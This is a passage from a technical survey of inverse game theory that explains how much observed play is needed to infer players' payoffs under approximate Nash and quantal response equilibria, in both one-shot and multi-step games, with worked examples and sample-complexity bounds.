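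### Players who are only approximately in equilibrium

If the players are in an α-approximate equilibrium, with α above zero and known to the observer, rare actions no longer make the problem impossible. Consider again the attacker who faces a defender on the left and goes left with probability π. Each time it goes left, it gives up R − L, so on average it gives up π(R − L) per round. The approximate equilibrium allows this loss to be at most α, which means that

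R − L ≤ α/π

Since payoffs lie between −1 and 1, R − L can never exceed 2, so the inequality has no effect when π is below α/2. For example, if α is 0.2 and the attacker goes left 5% of the time, R − L can be anything from −0.21 to 2. If it never goes left, the range is −0.2 to 2, so an observer who misses the rare action altogether still gets the feasible set almost right.

Barbara and colleagues show that the number of rounds required is now of order

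(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α)

The paper proves that this many are necessary when α is below 1/4 and ε is at most 1/128. The upper bound for the simple procedure has an additional term, √n · log(1/δ) / (εα), so the paper describes the procedure as optimal when ε is below roughly 1/√n. This restriction is mild because, at 95% confidence and ignoring constants, the additional term is smaller than the main one for any number of actions.

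A small α requires more data because the feasible set changes quickly when an action's probability is near α/2. With α = 0.1, R − L can be as high as 2 if the attacker goes left 5% of the time. If it goes left 6.5% of the time, the limit falls to 1.54, and the payoffs R = 1 and L = −1 are 0.23 away from the nearest feasible payoffs. An observer who wants an error below 0.1 must therefore distinguish 5% from 6.5%. With α = 0.01, the probabilities to distinguish are 0.5% and 0.65%. This takes about the same number of left attacks, but they happen a tenth as often, so the log must be ten times as long.

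The lower bound's dependence on n comes from a similar construction with many rare actions. One player takes its main action with probability 1 − α and divides the remaining α among the other n − 1 actions, making some slightly more likely than others. The observer has to learn which of these are more likely from the small share of rounds in which the player takes one of them.

The table shows how the rate grows for n = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ignoring constants. The last column gives the rate that a cruder proof would produce, with α² in place of α.

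| α | Rounds at the proven rate | Rounds if the rate had α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13,000 | 130,000 |
| 0.01 | 130,000 | 13 million |

At ε = 1/128, where the full lower bound begins to apply, all of these figures are about 160 times larger. The constants are again very large. The main term of the upper bound has a constant of nearly 600,000, and once this constant is included, the sufficient number of rounds in the first row is about 9 billion. A sharper analysis could presumably reduce the constant a great deal.

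An observer who believes that the players are in an exact equilibrium can also use the approximate version. Every exact equilibrium is an α-approximate equilibrium for any α, so the larger set of payoffs still contains the true ones, and the observer can estimate that set without assuming anything about rare actions. Barbara and colleagues suggest this for cases where a minimum probability would be too strong an assumption. For the agent that went left once in 1,000 rounds, any α above 0.002 keeps that one action from constraining the payoffs.

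A larger α requires less data but makes the inferred objective less precise, because it admits more payoffs, including some that get the agent's preferences slightly wrong. With α = 0.2, for example, a payoff table can fit an attacker who always goes right even if, under that table, going left would earn 0.2 more. Any table whose entries all lie within α of one another fits every possible behaviour, since no player could gain more than α by switching. A reported error is therefore hard to interpret without α, because an observer could reach a small ε with little data by choosing a large α, and the result would look accurate while ruling out very little.

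### Why the cost grows with 1/α and not 1/α²

The α² in the cruder rate comes from a natural first attempt at the proof, which starts with a payoff table that fits the true strategies. If the row player could gain some amount g, larger than α, by switching under the estimated strategies, the proof this time shrinks the table towards zero by multiplying every entry by α/g. This reduces the possible gain to exactly α and changes no entry by more than (g − α)/α.

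The difference g − α is at most the fall in the row player's average payoff when μ̂ replaces μ. A simple bound on that fall is the total error in the estimated probabilities, which is about √(n/m). Dividing by α and setting the result equal to ε gives m = n/(ε²α²).

Under the equilibrium condition, mistakes about some actions matter more than mistakes about others, which this argument doesn't take into account. An action's shortfall is the difference between its average payoff and that of the best action, and it lies between 0 and 2. In an α-approximate equilibrium, the player's average shortfall is at most α. The player can therefore take very bad actions only rarely, and actions with the maximum shortfall of 2 can have a total probability of at most α/2. Common actions must have small shortfalls, so miscounting them has little effect.

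Barbara and colleagues make this precise by asking which payoffs would make the sampling errors most harmful. Finding them is a knapsack problem, which involves filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. The capacity is the permitted average shortfall, α. The items are actions, and the most valuable are those that are most overcounted in the log in proportion to their true probability. If items can be divided, the best way to fill the bag is to take them in order of value per unit of capacity. Up to a constant factor, the worst case is therefore a group of actions that each have the maximum shortfall and together have a probability of at most α/2.

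The frequency of such a rare group can be estimated with a smaller absolute error than that of a common action. If α is 0.01, the group has a probability of at most 0.5%. After 10,000 rounds, the standard error of its frequency is about 0.07 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for an action that the player takes half the time. After m rounds, the error is about √(α/m) for one group, and √(αn/m) after allowing for every possible group. Dividing the second error by α and setting the result equal to ε gives m = n/(ε²α), which matches the lower bound.

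The reverse direction of the proof starts from a table that fits the estimated strategies. Such a table may assign a large shortfall to an action that the player sometimes takes but that never appeared in the log. The resulting error depends on the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the unseen actions. The missing mass shrinks roughly like 1/m, much faster than the other errors, and produces the additional term in the upper bound.

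### How this compares with a single agent

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a comparable lower bound for one agent acting alone. Their agent moves between S states for H steps, with A actions available in each. As in the 2021 work on transferable rewards, the observer can query both a simulator and the agent in any state. If the agent's policy is known but the dynamics are not, estimating the feasible rewards to within ε takes at least of order

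(H³SA / ε²) · (log(1/δ) + S)

queries when the dynamics can differ from step to step, and H² replaces H³ when they cannot. Sampling every state, action and step equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors.

If the agent's policy is unknown and may be random, Metelli and colleagues run into the same obstacle with rare actions. They too assume a minimum probability π_min, and show that the observer then needs at least

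SH · log(1/δ) / (8 · log(1/(1 − π_min)))

queries, which grows without limit as π_min approaches zero. So competition is not what makes rare actions a problem. It does make the problem harder to avoid, though. A single agent always has an optimal policy that involves no randomness, and one query per state and step is enough to learn such a policy. Many games, including the attacker's, have no equilibrium without randomness.

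The two settings differ more in whether the observer needs to know the probabilities of actions. For a single agent, how often it takes an action doesn't matter, only whether it ever does, because any action it takes must be optimal. If the observer knows which actions the agent takes and also knows the dynamics, the estimated set is exactly right. In a game, the observer also needs the probabilities, because one player's strategy determines what the other player's actions are worth.

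The opponent's strategy plays the same role in a game as the dynamics do for a single agent, so both formulas contain log(1/δ) plus the number of outcomes in an unknown distribution. That number is S for the next state and n for the opponent's action. The single-agent bound multiplies this sum by SA because each state-action pair has its own distribution to learn. In a one-shot game, one estimate of the opponent's strategy is enough to evaluate all of a player's actions.

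Apart from the zero-sum condition, these guarantees allow any payoffs within the permitted range. An observer who wants a more informative answer will usually add restrictions. Metelli and colleagues show that some natural restrictions make the estimates much less stable. Suppose the reward depends only on the state an agent reaches. The agent's chosen action leads to state X with probability 51% and otherwise to state Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability 50%. The agent must then value X at least as much as Y. If sampling error turns the 51% into 49%, the observer will conclude the opposite, and the estimated set of rewards will be wrong by at least 1, however small the error in the dynamics. Without the restriction, the observer could have explained the choice by a small reward for the action itself, and the estimated set would have barely changed. Requiring unused actions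 to be worse by a fixed margin can be even more damaging, because a small error in the dynamics may then leave no feasible reward.

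## Noisy play and payoffs built from known features

Even a perfect estimate of the feasible set for Nash players contains many possible payoffs. Barbara and colleagues mention two common assumptions that narrow them down: that a few parameters determine the payoffs, and that the players make mistakes in some regular way. Liao and colleagues make both assumptions. They build the payoff from known features and model play as a QRE of known temperature τ in a zero-sum game, so inferring the payoff amounts to solving linear equations.

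### What the players' mistakes reveal

In an exact Nash equilibrium, a player is indifferent between the actions it uses, so an observer cannot infer from its play how much is at stake. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), a player makes mistakes that lose more payoff less often, so an observer can infer the size of the loss from how often the player makes the mistake. In the attacker's game, the four pairs of target values below cannot be distinguished from exact Nash play, but each pair leads to different behaviour in a QRE with τ = 1.

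| Value of left and right targets | Attacker goes left | Defender guards left |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 52% | 64% |
| 200, 100 | 34% | 67% |
| 0, 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −2, −1 | 36% | 48% |

Let the row player have m actions and the column player n, and let N be the number of rounds in the log. In the logit formula, the probabilities of a player's actions all have the same denominator, which cancels when one probability is divided by another. Taking logarithms and comparing every action with action 1 gives

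Q(a,·)ν − Q(1,·)ν = τ · log(μ(a)/μ(1)), for a = 2, …, m

Q(·,1)ᵀμ − Q(·,b)ᵀμ = τ · log(ν(b)/ν(1)), for b = 2, …, n

There are m + n − 2 equations. Comparing other pairs of actions adds no independent equations. For example, the equation for actions 2 and 3 is the difference between two of these. Computing the players' strategies from Q is a non-linear problem because each strategy depends on the other, but the inverse problem is linear because the observer already has both strategies.

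A 10×10 game therefore gives 18 equations for 100 unknown entries, the same number as when Nash players mix over all their actions. The QRE equations are more informative, however. Some of their right-hand sides are nonzero unless both players choose uniformly at random, so they exclude the all-zero payoff and fix a scale. A QRE player also sometimes uses every action, so the observer always gets all 18 equations, whereas a pure Nash equilibrium gives only inequalities.

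### Two games with the same play

Suppose τ = 1, the row player chooses top 60% of the time, and the column player chooses left 50% of the time. Both of these games produce exactly that play.

| | Game A: left | Game A: right | Game B: left | Game B: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom | −0.405 | −0.405 | 0.845 | −0.655 |

In Game A, top is better than bottom by 0.405 whatever the column player does. Since 0.405 is log(0.6/0.4), the row player chooses top 60% of the time. The column player can't affect the payoff, so it chooses each side equally often.

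In Game B, top earns an average of 0.5 against this opponent and bottom earns 0.095, so the difference is again 0.405. The column player gives up 0.338 on average whichever side it chooses. But the best replies now form a cycle: left is the best reply to top, bottom to left, right to bottom, and top to right. Knowing the opponent's next move would help the row player in Game B but not in Game A.

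These games satisfy the same equations because, as Freihaut and Ramponi point out, the equations contain only each action's average payoff against the opponent's actual strategy. An opponent who favoured one side would reveal the difference, but this log contains no such opponent.

Many other games fit the same play. Subtracting Game A from Game B gives a table with 0 and 1 in the top row and 1.25 and −0.25 in the bottom row. Adding any multiple of this table to Game A leaves the play unchanged. For multiples between −0.32 and 0.32, top is still always better. Multiples above 0.32 produce the same cycle as Game B, and multiples below −0.32 produce a cycle in the opposite direction. Because the multiple can be arbitrarily large, an observer who knows the temperature can infer how much better top is on average, but can't put a limit on how much the players could win or lose in a single round.

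### Features and the rank condition

Liao and colleagues reduce the unknowns to the d feature weights by writing the payoff as Q(a,b) = φ(a,b) · θ, where φ(a,b) lists the feature values for a pair of actions. The equations then take the form

Xθ = y

Each row of X contains the difference in features between one action and action 1, averaged over the opponent's play. The vector y contains the log-ratios multiplied by τ, with the sign reversed for the column player if its features are subtracted in the opposite order. A 10×10 game with five features gives 18 equations in five unknowns.

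Liao and colleagues prove that the players' exact strategies determine the weights uniquely if and only if X has rank d, that is, if no column of X is a linear combination of the others. If two sets of weights both solve the equations, their difference ξ satisfies Xξ = 0. When the rank is d, ξ must be 0, so the two sets are the same. When the rank is lower, some nonzero ξ also satisfies Xξ = 0, and adding any multiple of it to the true weights gives another solution. The weights can therefore be identified only if there are at most m + n − 2 features.

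The rank condition can fail even when there are enough equations. Suppose Games A and B are built from two features. One is a table with 0 in the top row and −1 in the bottom row, and the other is the difference between the two games. Game A then has weights (0.405, 0) and Game B has weights (0.405, 1). There are two equations and two unknowns, but the difference table drops out of both equations when the row player mixes 60–40 and the column player mixes 50–50. The rank is therefore 1, and the observer learns nothing about the second weight.

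If the true weights were (1, 0), the row player would choose top 73% of the time. The difference table would then reappear in the column player's equation, and the observer could identify both weights from the play. Because the rank condition also depends on how the players behave, the observer cannot check it from the list of features alone.

Any equations beyond the d needed to find the weights provide a partial check on the model, since the wrong features usually cannot satisfy them all. If d equals m + n − 2 and the rank condition holds, no equations are left for this check, and for any play in which every action appears, some set of weights will fit.

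### Payoffs that separate

Freihaut and Ramponi study a case in which the zero-sum structure is enough to identify the payoff up to an additive constant. They assume that the payoff is separable, meaning that it is the sum of one part that depends on the row player's action and another that depends on the column player's:

Q(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)

In a one-shot game, the opponent's strategy cancels out of the equations, which become

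f(a) − f(1) = τ · log(μ(a)/μ(1))

g(1) − g(b) = τ · log(ν(b)/ν(1))

The row player's choices reveal f, and the column player's reveal g, the part of the row player's payoff that depends on the column player's action. The column player's choices reveal g because the game is zero-sum, so its own payoff includes the negative of g. In a game that was not zero-sum, nothing would reveal g. Freihaut and Ramponi derive the result for a state of a Markov game, where they write the equations for f as a matrix whose rank is one less than the number of actions. The rank is one short because adding the same number to every f(a) leaves the equations unchanged. They suggest that the opponent supplies the information that in single-agent problems has to come from watching a second expert.

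However, separability is a very strong assumption. It implies that a player's best action never depends on what its opponent does, so the game has no strategic interaction. Game A and copies of it with a constant added are the only separable payoffs that fit the 60–40 and 50–50 play above. An observer who assumed separability would therefore report Game A even if the players were playing Game B.

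The mistake would not show up in the log either, because a separable payoff can fit any play in which every action appears. In one log of the attacker's game, the attacker went left in 52.2% of rounds and the defender guarded left in 63.8%. A separable payoff fits this log perfectly if going left is worth 0.09 more to the attacker than going right, whether or not the defender is there, and the attacker loses 0.57 whenever the defender guards left. In the real game, however, an attack on the left earns 2 if the target is unguarded and nothing otherwise.

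### Getting more equations

An observer can also look for play that provides more equations. Freihaut and Ramponi return to the stag hunt, this time with noisy hunters who have the same payoffs but different temperatures. One hunts stag 78% of the time and the other 89%. Their figures fit temperatures of 2 and 1 respectively, although they list the first as 0.5, which is its inverse. Let u be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunter goes for the stag, and v the advantage of hare over stag when the other goes for a hare. The two hunters' choices give

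0.89u − 0.11v = 2 · log(0.78/0.22) = 2.53

0.78u − 0.22v = 1 · log(0.89/0.11) = 2.09

The solution is u ≈ 2.97 and v ≈ 1.03, close to the true values of 3 and 1. Both rival games that fitted the Nash hunters, "not both hare" and the prisoner's dilemma, have v = −1, so the noisy play rules them out. The observer still cannot recover the individual payoffs, and so cannot tell whether the hunters would rather both hunt stag or both hunt hare. The method also requires that the observer knows the hunters have the same payoffs, and that the hunters have different temperatures. If they were equally noisy and behaved identically, the two equations would be the same.

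Freihaut and Ramponi adopt the QRE partly because they take it to be unique. It is unique in zero-sum games, but not in all games. In a stag hunt with a temperature of 0.2, there is one QRE in which both players almost always hunt stag and another in which each does so less than 1% of the time. The equations for inferring payoffs hold in both, but the payoffs alone don't determine which one the players will play.

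Observing the same agent in different groups can provide additional equations that constrain its rewards. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) studies multi-step games in which agents may care about one another's rewards as well as their own. If an agent appears in two groups whose members affect the environment in sufficiently different ways, the observer can narrow down its rewards. If every agent appears in two such groups and a rank condition holds for each pair, the observer can recover all the agents' own rewards up to a constant.

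In a one-shot game, each new opponent strategy gives m − 1 more equations about the row player. For a 10×10 game with no known features, ten opponents with sufficiently different strategies would give 90 equations if the row player adapted to each as the QRE formula describes. If one of those opponents was also a QRE player in the zero-sum game, its choices would give nine more equations. The 99 equations would determine all 100 payoff entries up to a single constant.

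### Estimating the weights from a log

With a finite log, Liao and colleagues count how often each player takes each action and put these frequencies into X and y to get estimates X̂ and ŷ. Sampling error means that the equations usually have no exact solution if there are more of them than unknowns. The observer therefore chooses the weights that come closest, by minimising the sum of squared differences ‖X̂θ − ŷ‖². The solution is

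θ̂ = (X̂ᵀX̂)⁻¹ X̂ᵀŷ

The estimated payoff matrix Q̂ follows by multiplying the features by these weights. If the rank condition holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ the squared error, added up over all the entries of the matrix, is at most of order

(m² + n² + (m + n) · log(1/δ)) / N

For a 10×10 game and δ = 0.05, this is about 260/N. The error itself therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, as it does for Nash play.

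The proof traces how error in the counts carries through to the payoffs. The squared total error in the row player's estimated probabilities is of order (m + log(1/δ))/N. This error enters up to m log-ratios, which multiplies its square by m and produces the m² in the bound. The column player contributes n² in the same way. Virk and colleagues also estimate the temperature. They use the same equations and bound the squared error of the weights by a term of order (m + n) · log(1/δ)/N.

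The dependence on m looks very different in the two bounds, but both leave out constants that can matter more than m. Virk and colleagues' constants depend on the size of the features, the smallest probability of any action, the temperature, and the smallest singular value of X, which measures how close the equations are to being redundant. Liao and colleagues' proof contains similar quantities.

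**Rare actions.** The equations use logarithms of probabilities, which are hard to estimate for rare actions. If a player has two actions with probabilities p and 1 − p, the standard error of the estimated log-ratio after N rounds is about 1/√(Np(1 − p)). After 1,000 rounds, this is 0.065 for a player who mixes 60–40 and 0.32 for one who mixes 99–1. The second player takes its rare action only about ten times, so a few more or fewer would change the estimate considerably.

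Liao and colleagues' guarantee applies only once the bound on a player's total sampling error is smaller than the probability of that player's least likely action. With two actions per player and 95% confidence, this takes about 107 rounds if the rarest action has a probability of 40%, and about 171,000 if it has a probability of 1%. The real error can be much smaller than such guarantees suggest. Freihaut and Ramponi bound the error in the logarithm of a probability by a multiple of 1/p, where p is the smallest action probability, but the standard error grows only with 1/√p. For an action with a probability of 1%, after 100,000 rounds, their bound is 0.86 at 95% confidence, whereas the standard error is 0.03.

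Which action is labeled action 1 also matters, because its probability appears in all of a player's equations. Suppose a player takes one action 1% of the time and two others 49.5% of the time each. After 1,000 rounds, the log-ratio of the two common actions has a standard error of 0.06. If the rare action is action 1, both of the player's log-ratios have a standard error of 0.32. Liao and colleagues' least-squares formula weights every equation equally, even when some log-ratios are much noisier than others.

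The observer multiplies each log-ratio by the temperature τ, so a high temperature magnifies the sampling error. A low temperature makes bad actions rare, which increases the error in the log-ratio itself. The table shows how these effects combine for a player with two actions whose average payoffs differ by 1.

| Temperature | Better action's share | Standard error of the estimated difference after 1,000 rounds |
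|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | Usually no estimate |

At a temperature of 0.1, there is a 96% chance that the worse action never appears in the log. If it never appears, the estimated log-ratio is infinite. An observer learns the most from a player that chooses the better action a little over 90% of the time, but a well-trained agent's mistakes may be too rare to measure.

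The equations in the attacker's game are nearly redundant, since the singular values of X are about 1.01 and 0.16. The larger corresponds to raising one target's value while lowering the other's, which changes the equations substantially. The smaller corresponds to raising both values together, which changes them little, so an error in the log-ratios can become up to six times as large when the observer solves for the weights. This is why the two 1,000-round logs of this game gave target values with similar ratios but quite different sizes.

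The m² in Liao and colleagues' bound understates how quickly the guarantee weakens as a game gets larger. The bound treats the smallest action probability as a constant, but with m actions this probability cannot exceed 1/m. The proof divides by its square, which adds another factor of at least m². The sum of the squared feature sizes over all m × n pairs of actions is also treated as a constant. If features are about the same size for every pair, doubling the number of actions for both players multiplies this sum by four. Larger games also have more equations, which may make X less redundant and partly offset these effects.

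### When the log does not determine the weights

If the rank condition fails, many sets of weights fit the players' exact strategies. This is clear from the features alone if two of them are identical or there are more than m + n − 2 of them, because the columns of X̂ are then dependent whatever the log contains. But if the condition fails only because of the strategies the players use, sampling error in a finite log will usually make the columns of X̂ independent. The least-squares formula then returns a single answer, with no sign that the condition has failed.

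In this example, the features are again the two built from Games A and B, and the players are really in Game A, where the second weight is 0. In one log of 1,000 rounds, the row player chooses top 610 times and the column player chooses left 510 times, so the formula gives a second weight of 1.6. In another log, top appears 590 times and left 510 times, and the formula gives −1.6. Both logs are within one standard error of the expected counts, but the estimated games have cycles in opposite directions, while the real game has no cycle.

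To deal with this, Liao and colleagues report a confidence set, which contains all the weights that meet two conditions:

‖X̂θ − ŷ‖² ≤ κ and ‖θ‖² ≤ M

The threshold κ allows for sampling error, and M limits the overall size of the weights. If κ is large enough for the error in the estimated strategies, the confidence set contains every feasible set of weights with high probability. If κ also shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the Hausdorff distance between the confidence set and the feasible set is at most of order

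√((m² + n² + (m + n) · log(1/δ)) / N)

Their formula for κ depends on the true probability of each player's rarest action, which the observer has to estimate or assume.

Without the limit M, the feasible set would be infinitely wide, so the observer's choice of M partly determines its width. With M = 4 and unlimited data from the 60–40 and 50–50 play, the first weight is 0.405 and the second can be anything from −1.96 to 1.96. The data determine the first weight, but M alone sets the ends of the second weight's range. A report of such a set should therefore show which directions the data constrain.

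If an observer needs a single answer, Liao and colleagues suggest choosing the feasible weights with the smallest overall size, which they say avoids needlessly large coefficients and makes the estimate more stable. They prove that if none of the m + n − 2 equations is redundant, the estimate approaches this solution with an error of order (m² + n²)/√N. That solution need not be the true payoff. In the example above, if the observer treats each of the four entries as a separate feature, the smallest payoff that fits is Game A with 0.203 added to every entry. With enough data, an observer using this rule would become confident in Game A even if the players were playing Game B.

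With the two features built from Games A and B, the column player's equation reduces to 0 = 0 at the true strategies. This violates the condition about redundant equations, so the guarantee does not apply. Computing the smallest solution from X̂ would give the same unstable answers as ordinary least squares, 1.6 and −1.6.

### What the simulations found

Liao and colleagues tested both situations on simulated one-shot games. The players played an exact QRE with a temperature of 2, and the observer knew the temperature and the features. The logs ranged from 1,000 to 1 million rounds, with 100 repetitions at each length.

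| | Identified weights | Partially identified weights |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 × 6 | 6 × 6 |
| Features (d) | 2 | 6 |
| Equations (m + n − 2) | 8 | 10 |
| Error in weights and payoffs | Falls roughly as 1/√N | Need not fall to zero |
| Error in predicted play | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |

In the 4×6 game, the true weights were 0.8 and −0.6, and the estimates approached them at close to the predicted rate. In the 6×6 game, the observer reported one set of weights from the confidence set, using M = 4 and κ = 1,000/N. The weights were only partially identified even though there were more equations than weights, so counting equations would have wrongly suggested that the weights were fully identified.

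The failure to recover the payoffs in the 6×6 game is more serious than the failure to recover the weights. If two features were identical, for example, the observer could not tell how to divide the weight between them, but every division would give the same payoff matrix. In this simulation, the estimated payoff matrix did not necessarily approach the true one, so the observer could not be sure which game the players were playing. The strategies computed from the estimated payoffs still approached the players' real strategies as the log grew. An observer who judged the inferred payoffs only by how well they reproduced the observed play would have been equally satisfied with the results in both games.

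## Multi-step games and the states that play never visits

In a multi-step game, an observer who has inferred the players' long-run values must still subtract the expected future value to recover the reward. That requires data on how the game moves between states and on how the players behave in every state that could come next.

### From long-run values to rewards

Liao and colleagues study zero-sum games of H steps between QRE players of known temperature. The log contains T episodes, each a complete play of the game. For each step h, their method works as follows.

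1. Count how often each player took each action in each state, and use the frequencies as the policies.
2. Solve for the long-run values Q(s, a, b). Each state gives m + n − 2 equations of the same form as in a one-shot game. The same d weights apply in every state, so the observer can pool the equations from all S states.
3. Compute what each state is worth: V(s) = μᵀQν + τ · entropy(μ) − τ · entropy(ν). The entropy terms appear because QRE players behave as though they earned a bonus for spreading out their choices.
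4. Estimate the next-state probabilities from the moves in the log, and subtract the discounted value of the next state from Q(s, a, b). What remains is the reward r(s, a, b).

Suppose the attacker's game with the alarm lasts two rounds and starts in the quiet state, with τ = 1 and no discounting. By the formula in step 3, round two is worth 0.72 to the attacker if the alarm is still quiet and 0.37 if it has gone off. Being blocked in round one lowers the attacker's expected round-two payoff by 0.35, so it plays round one as though the targets were worth 2.35 and 1.35. An observer who mistook round one for a one-shot game would report those values. Subtracting the 0.35 from each gives the correct values, 2 and 1.

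The subtraction can go wrong even with unlimited data. Suppose the alarm also makes the attacker pay a fine of 1 in round two, whatever either player does there. The attacker cannot avoid the fine by then, so it does not affect play in round two. In round one it gives the attacker more reason to avoid being blocked, just as an immediate fine of 1 for a blocked attack would. The observer can tell that being blocked is expensive but not when the attacker pays. In the example above, the observer avoided this problem only by assuming that a guarded target earns nothing in either state.

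Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MA-UITD*, avoid estimating next-state probabilities. For each action of an agent, their method learns the discounted total of the features that tend to follow it, averaged over what the other agents do. The same weights convert this total into a long-run value and a single state's features into its reward. The method needs only a fixed log, and Zhang and colleagues applied it to recordings of animals foraging together. They look for a reward compatible with the behaviour and do not claim to find the true one.

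### Where the errors come from

In Liao and colleagues' method, the error in a recovered reward is at most the sum of the errors in the long-run value Q, the next-state probabilities, and the next state's value V. Errors in the estimated policies enter twice, because the observer uses the policies to find Q at one step and V at the next. They do not accumulate from step to step, because the observer computes the value of a state at step 4, for example, directly from play at step 4 and not from the rewards recovered for later steps. A badly estimated policy at step 4 therefore affects only the rewards for steps 3 and 4.

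Long games are harder mainly because the reward is a small difference between large numbers. Liao and colleagues use rewards between 0 and 1, but with six steps and five actions per player, they have to allow for long-run values of about 25. In an endless game with γ = 0.99, values can reach 100, where a 1% error is as large as the whole range of rewards.

Next-state probabilities also need more data than policies do, because they depend on the combination of both players' actions. Suppose play reaches a state in 10% of episodes, and each player has an action there that it takes 4% of the time. In 100,000 episodes, each player takes its rare action about 400 times in that state, but they take them together only about 16 times. Features help here too, since they let the observer learn about one pair of actions from data on other pairs.

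### How often play must reach each state

The counting method estimates the policies in each state separately, so it needs enough visits to all of them. Liao and colleagues assume that at every step, play reaches every state with probability at least C. They then show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated policies are within ε of the true ones in every state and at every step if the number of episodes is

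T = log(2HS/δ) / (2C²) + max(m, n) · log(4HS/δ) / (2Cε²)

An error of ε means the estimated probability of any group of actions is off by at most ε. The result also requires every action to have a probability of at least 2ε. The table applies the formula to a game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05.

| Least probability of reaching a state (C) | Episodes |
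|---|---|
| 0.25, the highest possible with four states | 189,000 |
| 0.1 | 473,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.76 million |
| 0.001 | 50.7 million |
| 0 | No finite number |

In the rows where C is positive, the formula gives the number of episodes needed to visit the least-visited state roughly 50,000 times. When C is very small, the C² term increases that number in case a rare state turns up even less often than expected.

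These episodes guarantee accurate estimates of the policies but not of the rewards. Liao and colleagues' theorem about rewards applies to this game only after about 3.8 million episodes, if C is 0.1 and the rarest action has a probability of 4%. Its bound on the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets of feasible rewards shrinks roughly as 1/√T. With two features and rewards that range from 0 to 1, the bound at 3.8 million episodes is 0.19, leaving out constants.

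The assumption about C also covers the first step, so any game that always starts in the same state violates it. The two-round attacker's game does, because the alarm is never on in round one. Not knowing the rewards for a situation that cannot arise does no harm in practice, but the theorem limits the largest error over all states and steps, so it no longer applies. Large games are a more serious problem because C cannot exceed 1/S in a game with S states. A game with 1,000 states and otherwise the same numbers would need at least 88 million episodes, even if play visited all the states equally often.

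### States that the players avoid

If play never reaches some state, the formula gives no finite number of episodes, and the unvisited state may be what explains the play. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a zero-sum game with three states. Player 2 alone decides whether the game moves from the first state to the second or the third. Neither player earns anything in the second state. In the third, they play a further game that is worth 1 to player 1 and therefore −1 to player 2. In equilibrium, player 2 always chooses the second state.

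An observer of this equilibrium learns only that the third state is worth at least 0 to player 1, since player 2 would otherwise go there every time. The observer cannot tell which actions are good there, how player 1 would respond, or whether the state is worth 0.01 or 100. Yet the equilibrium depends on the rewards in that state. The same problem arises in any equilibrium that relies on a deterrent so effective that nobody tests it.

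QRE players take every action with positive probability, so they sometimes visit every reachable state, but the visits can be very rare. If entering the third state lowers player 2's total payoff by 1 and the temperature is 0.1, player 2 enters it about once in 22,000 episodes. The observer has to learn both players' policies in that state from those few visits.

Known features can help an observer infer rewards in unvisited states if the same weights apply in every state. In the attacker's game, for instance, an observer who knew that the alarm halves the value of each target could infer the rewards in the alarmed state from quiet rounds alone. But this is extrapolation, and the observer could not check from a log without alarms whether the alarm halves those values.

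### Giving less weight to rare states

The counting method gives the equations from every state equal weight, so a state visited three times counts as much as one visited three million times. If play never visits a state, the estimated probabilities there are zero and their logarithms are not finite. Liao and colleagues therefore propose a variant with two changes.

They assume that each player's log-probabilities are, up to a constant in each state, a weighted sum of known policy features, with the same weights in every state at a given step. The observer uses maximum-likelihood estimation to find the weights that make the recorded play most probable. Because states share these weights, data from common states provides information about rare ones. The observer also weights each state's equations by how often play reached that state. The resulting bound still shrinks at roughly 1/√T but no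 longer contains C.

The variant achieves this partly by measuring error differently. The original measure is the largest error in any state, whereas the new one is the average error, weighted by how often play visits each state. Suppose play is in the quiet state 99% of the time, and the estimated reward is off by 0.02 there and by 1 in the alarmed state. The error is 1 under the original measure and about 0.03 under the new one. A state that play never visits has no weight, so an observer could know nothing about its rewards and still have an error of zero.

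Liao and colleagues argue that errors in rare states matter little because such states have little effect on overall decisions. This argument is reasonable for describing how the same two players usually behave, but poor for finding out what an agent would do in an emergency or what keeps its opponent from provoking one.

Suitable policy features may also be hard to find. In a QRE, the log-probability of an action depends on its average payoff against the opponent's policy in that state. The natural policy features are therefore the payoff features averaged over the opponent's choices, and the observer doesn't know these averages in advance. The assumption also sets a minimum probability for every action. With five actions, this minimum is 2.7% if the policy features have length at most 1, and 0.05% if they have length at most 3.

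Both versions of the theorem also require a form of coverage, in that the payoff features must vary enough during play that no linear combination of them is always zero. If each pairing of state and actions has its own feature, play must visit every pairing. Sharing features between states relaxes this requirement, but only to the extent that the payoffs actually have the structure the shared features assume.

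### A simulation with accurate play and inaccurate rewards

Liao and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated game with four states, six steps and five actions per player, the same size as in the table above. The reward had two features, the temperature was 2, and they repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured the error in both the recovered rewards and the equilibrium play those rewards would produce. The last column shows what the reward error would have been if all of it had shrunk as 1/√N, where N is the sample size.

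| Sample size | Error in play | Error in rewards | Reward error at a 1/√N rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.00708 | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| 20,000 | 0.00511 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| 50,000 | 0.00328 | 1.56 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 0.00241 | 1.44 | 0.78 |

With ten times more data, the error in play fell by a factor of 2.9, close to the 3.2 that a 1/√N rate predicts. The error in rewards fell by a factor of only 1.7, and the last doubling of the data reduced it by just 8%. The four reward errors are close to what a permanent error of about 1.28 plus sampling error that shrinks as 1/√N would produce. Four points cannot establish that the permanent error exists, but they give little reason to expect the reward error to reach zero.

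This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the distance between two sets. In each run of the simulation, the algorithm picked one reward from its estimated set, and Liao and colleagues compared that reward with the true one. The theorem guarantees only that some feasible reward lies close to the one the algorithm picked. If that feasible reward is not the true one, more data may not reduce the error.

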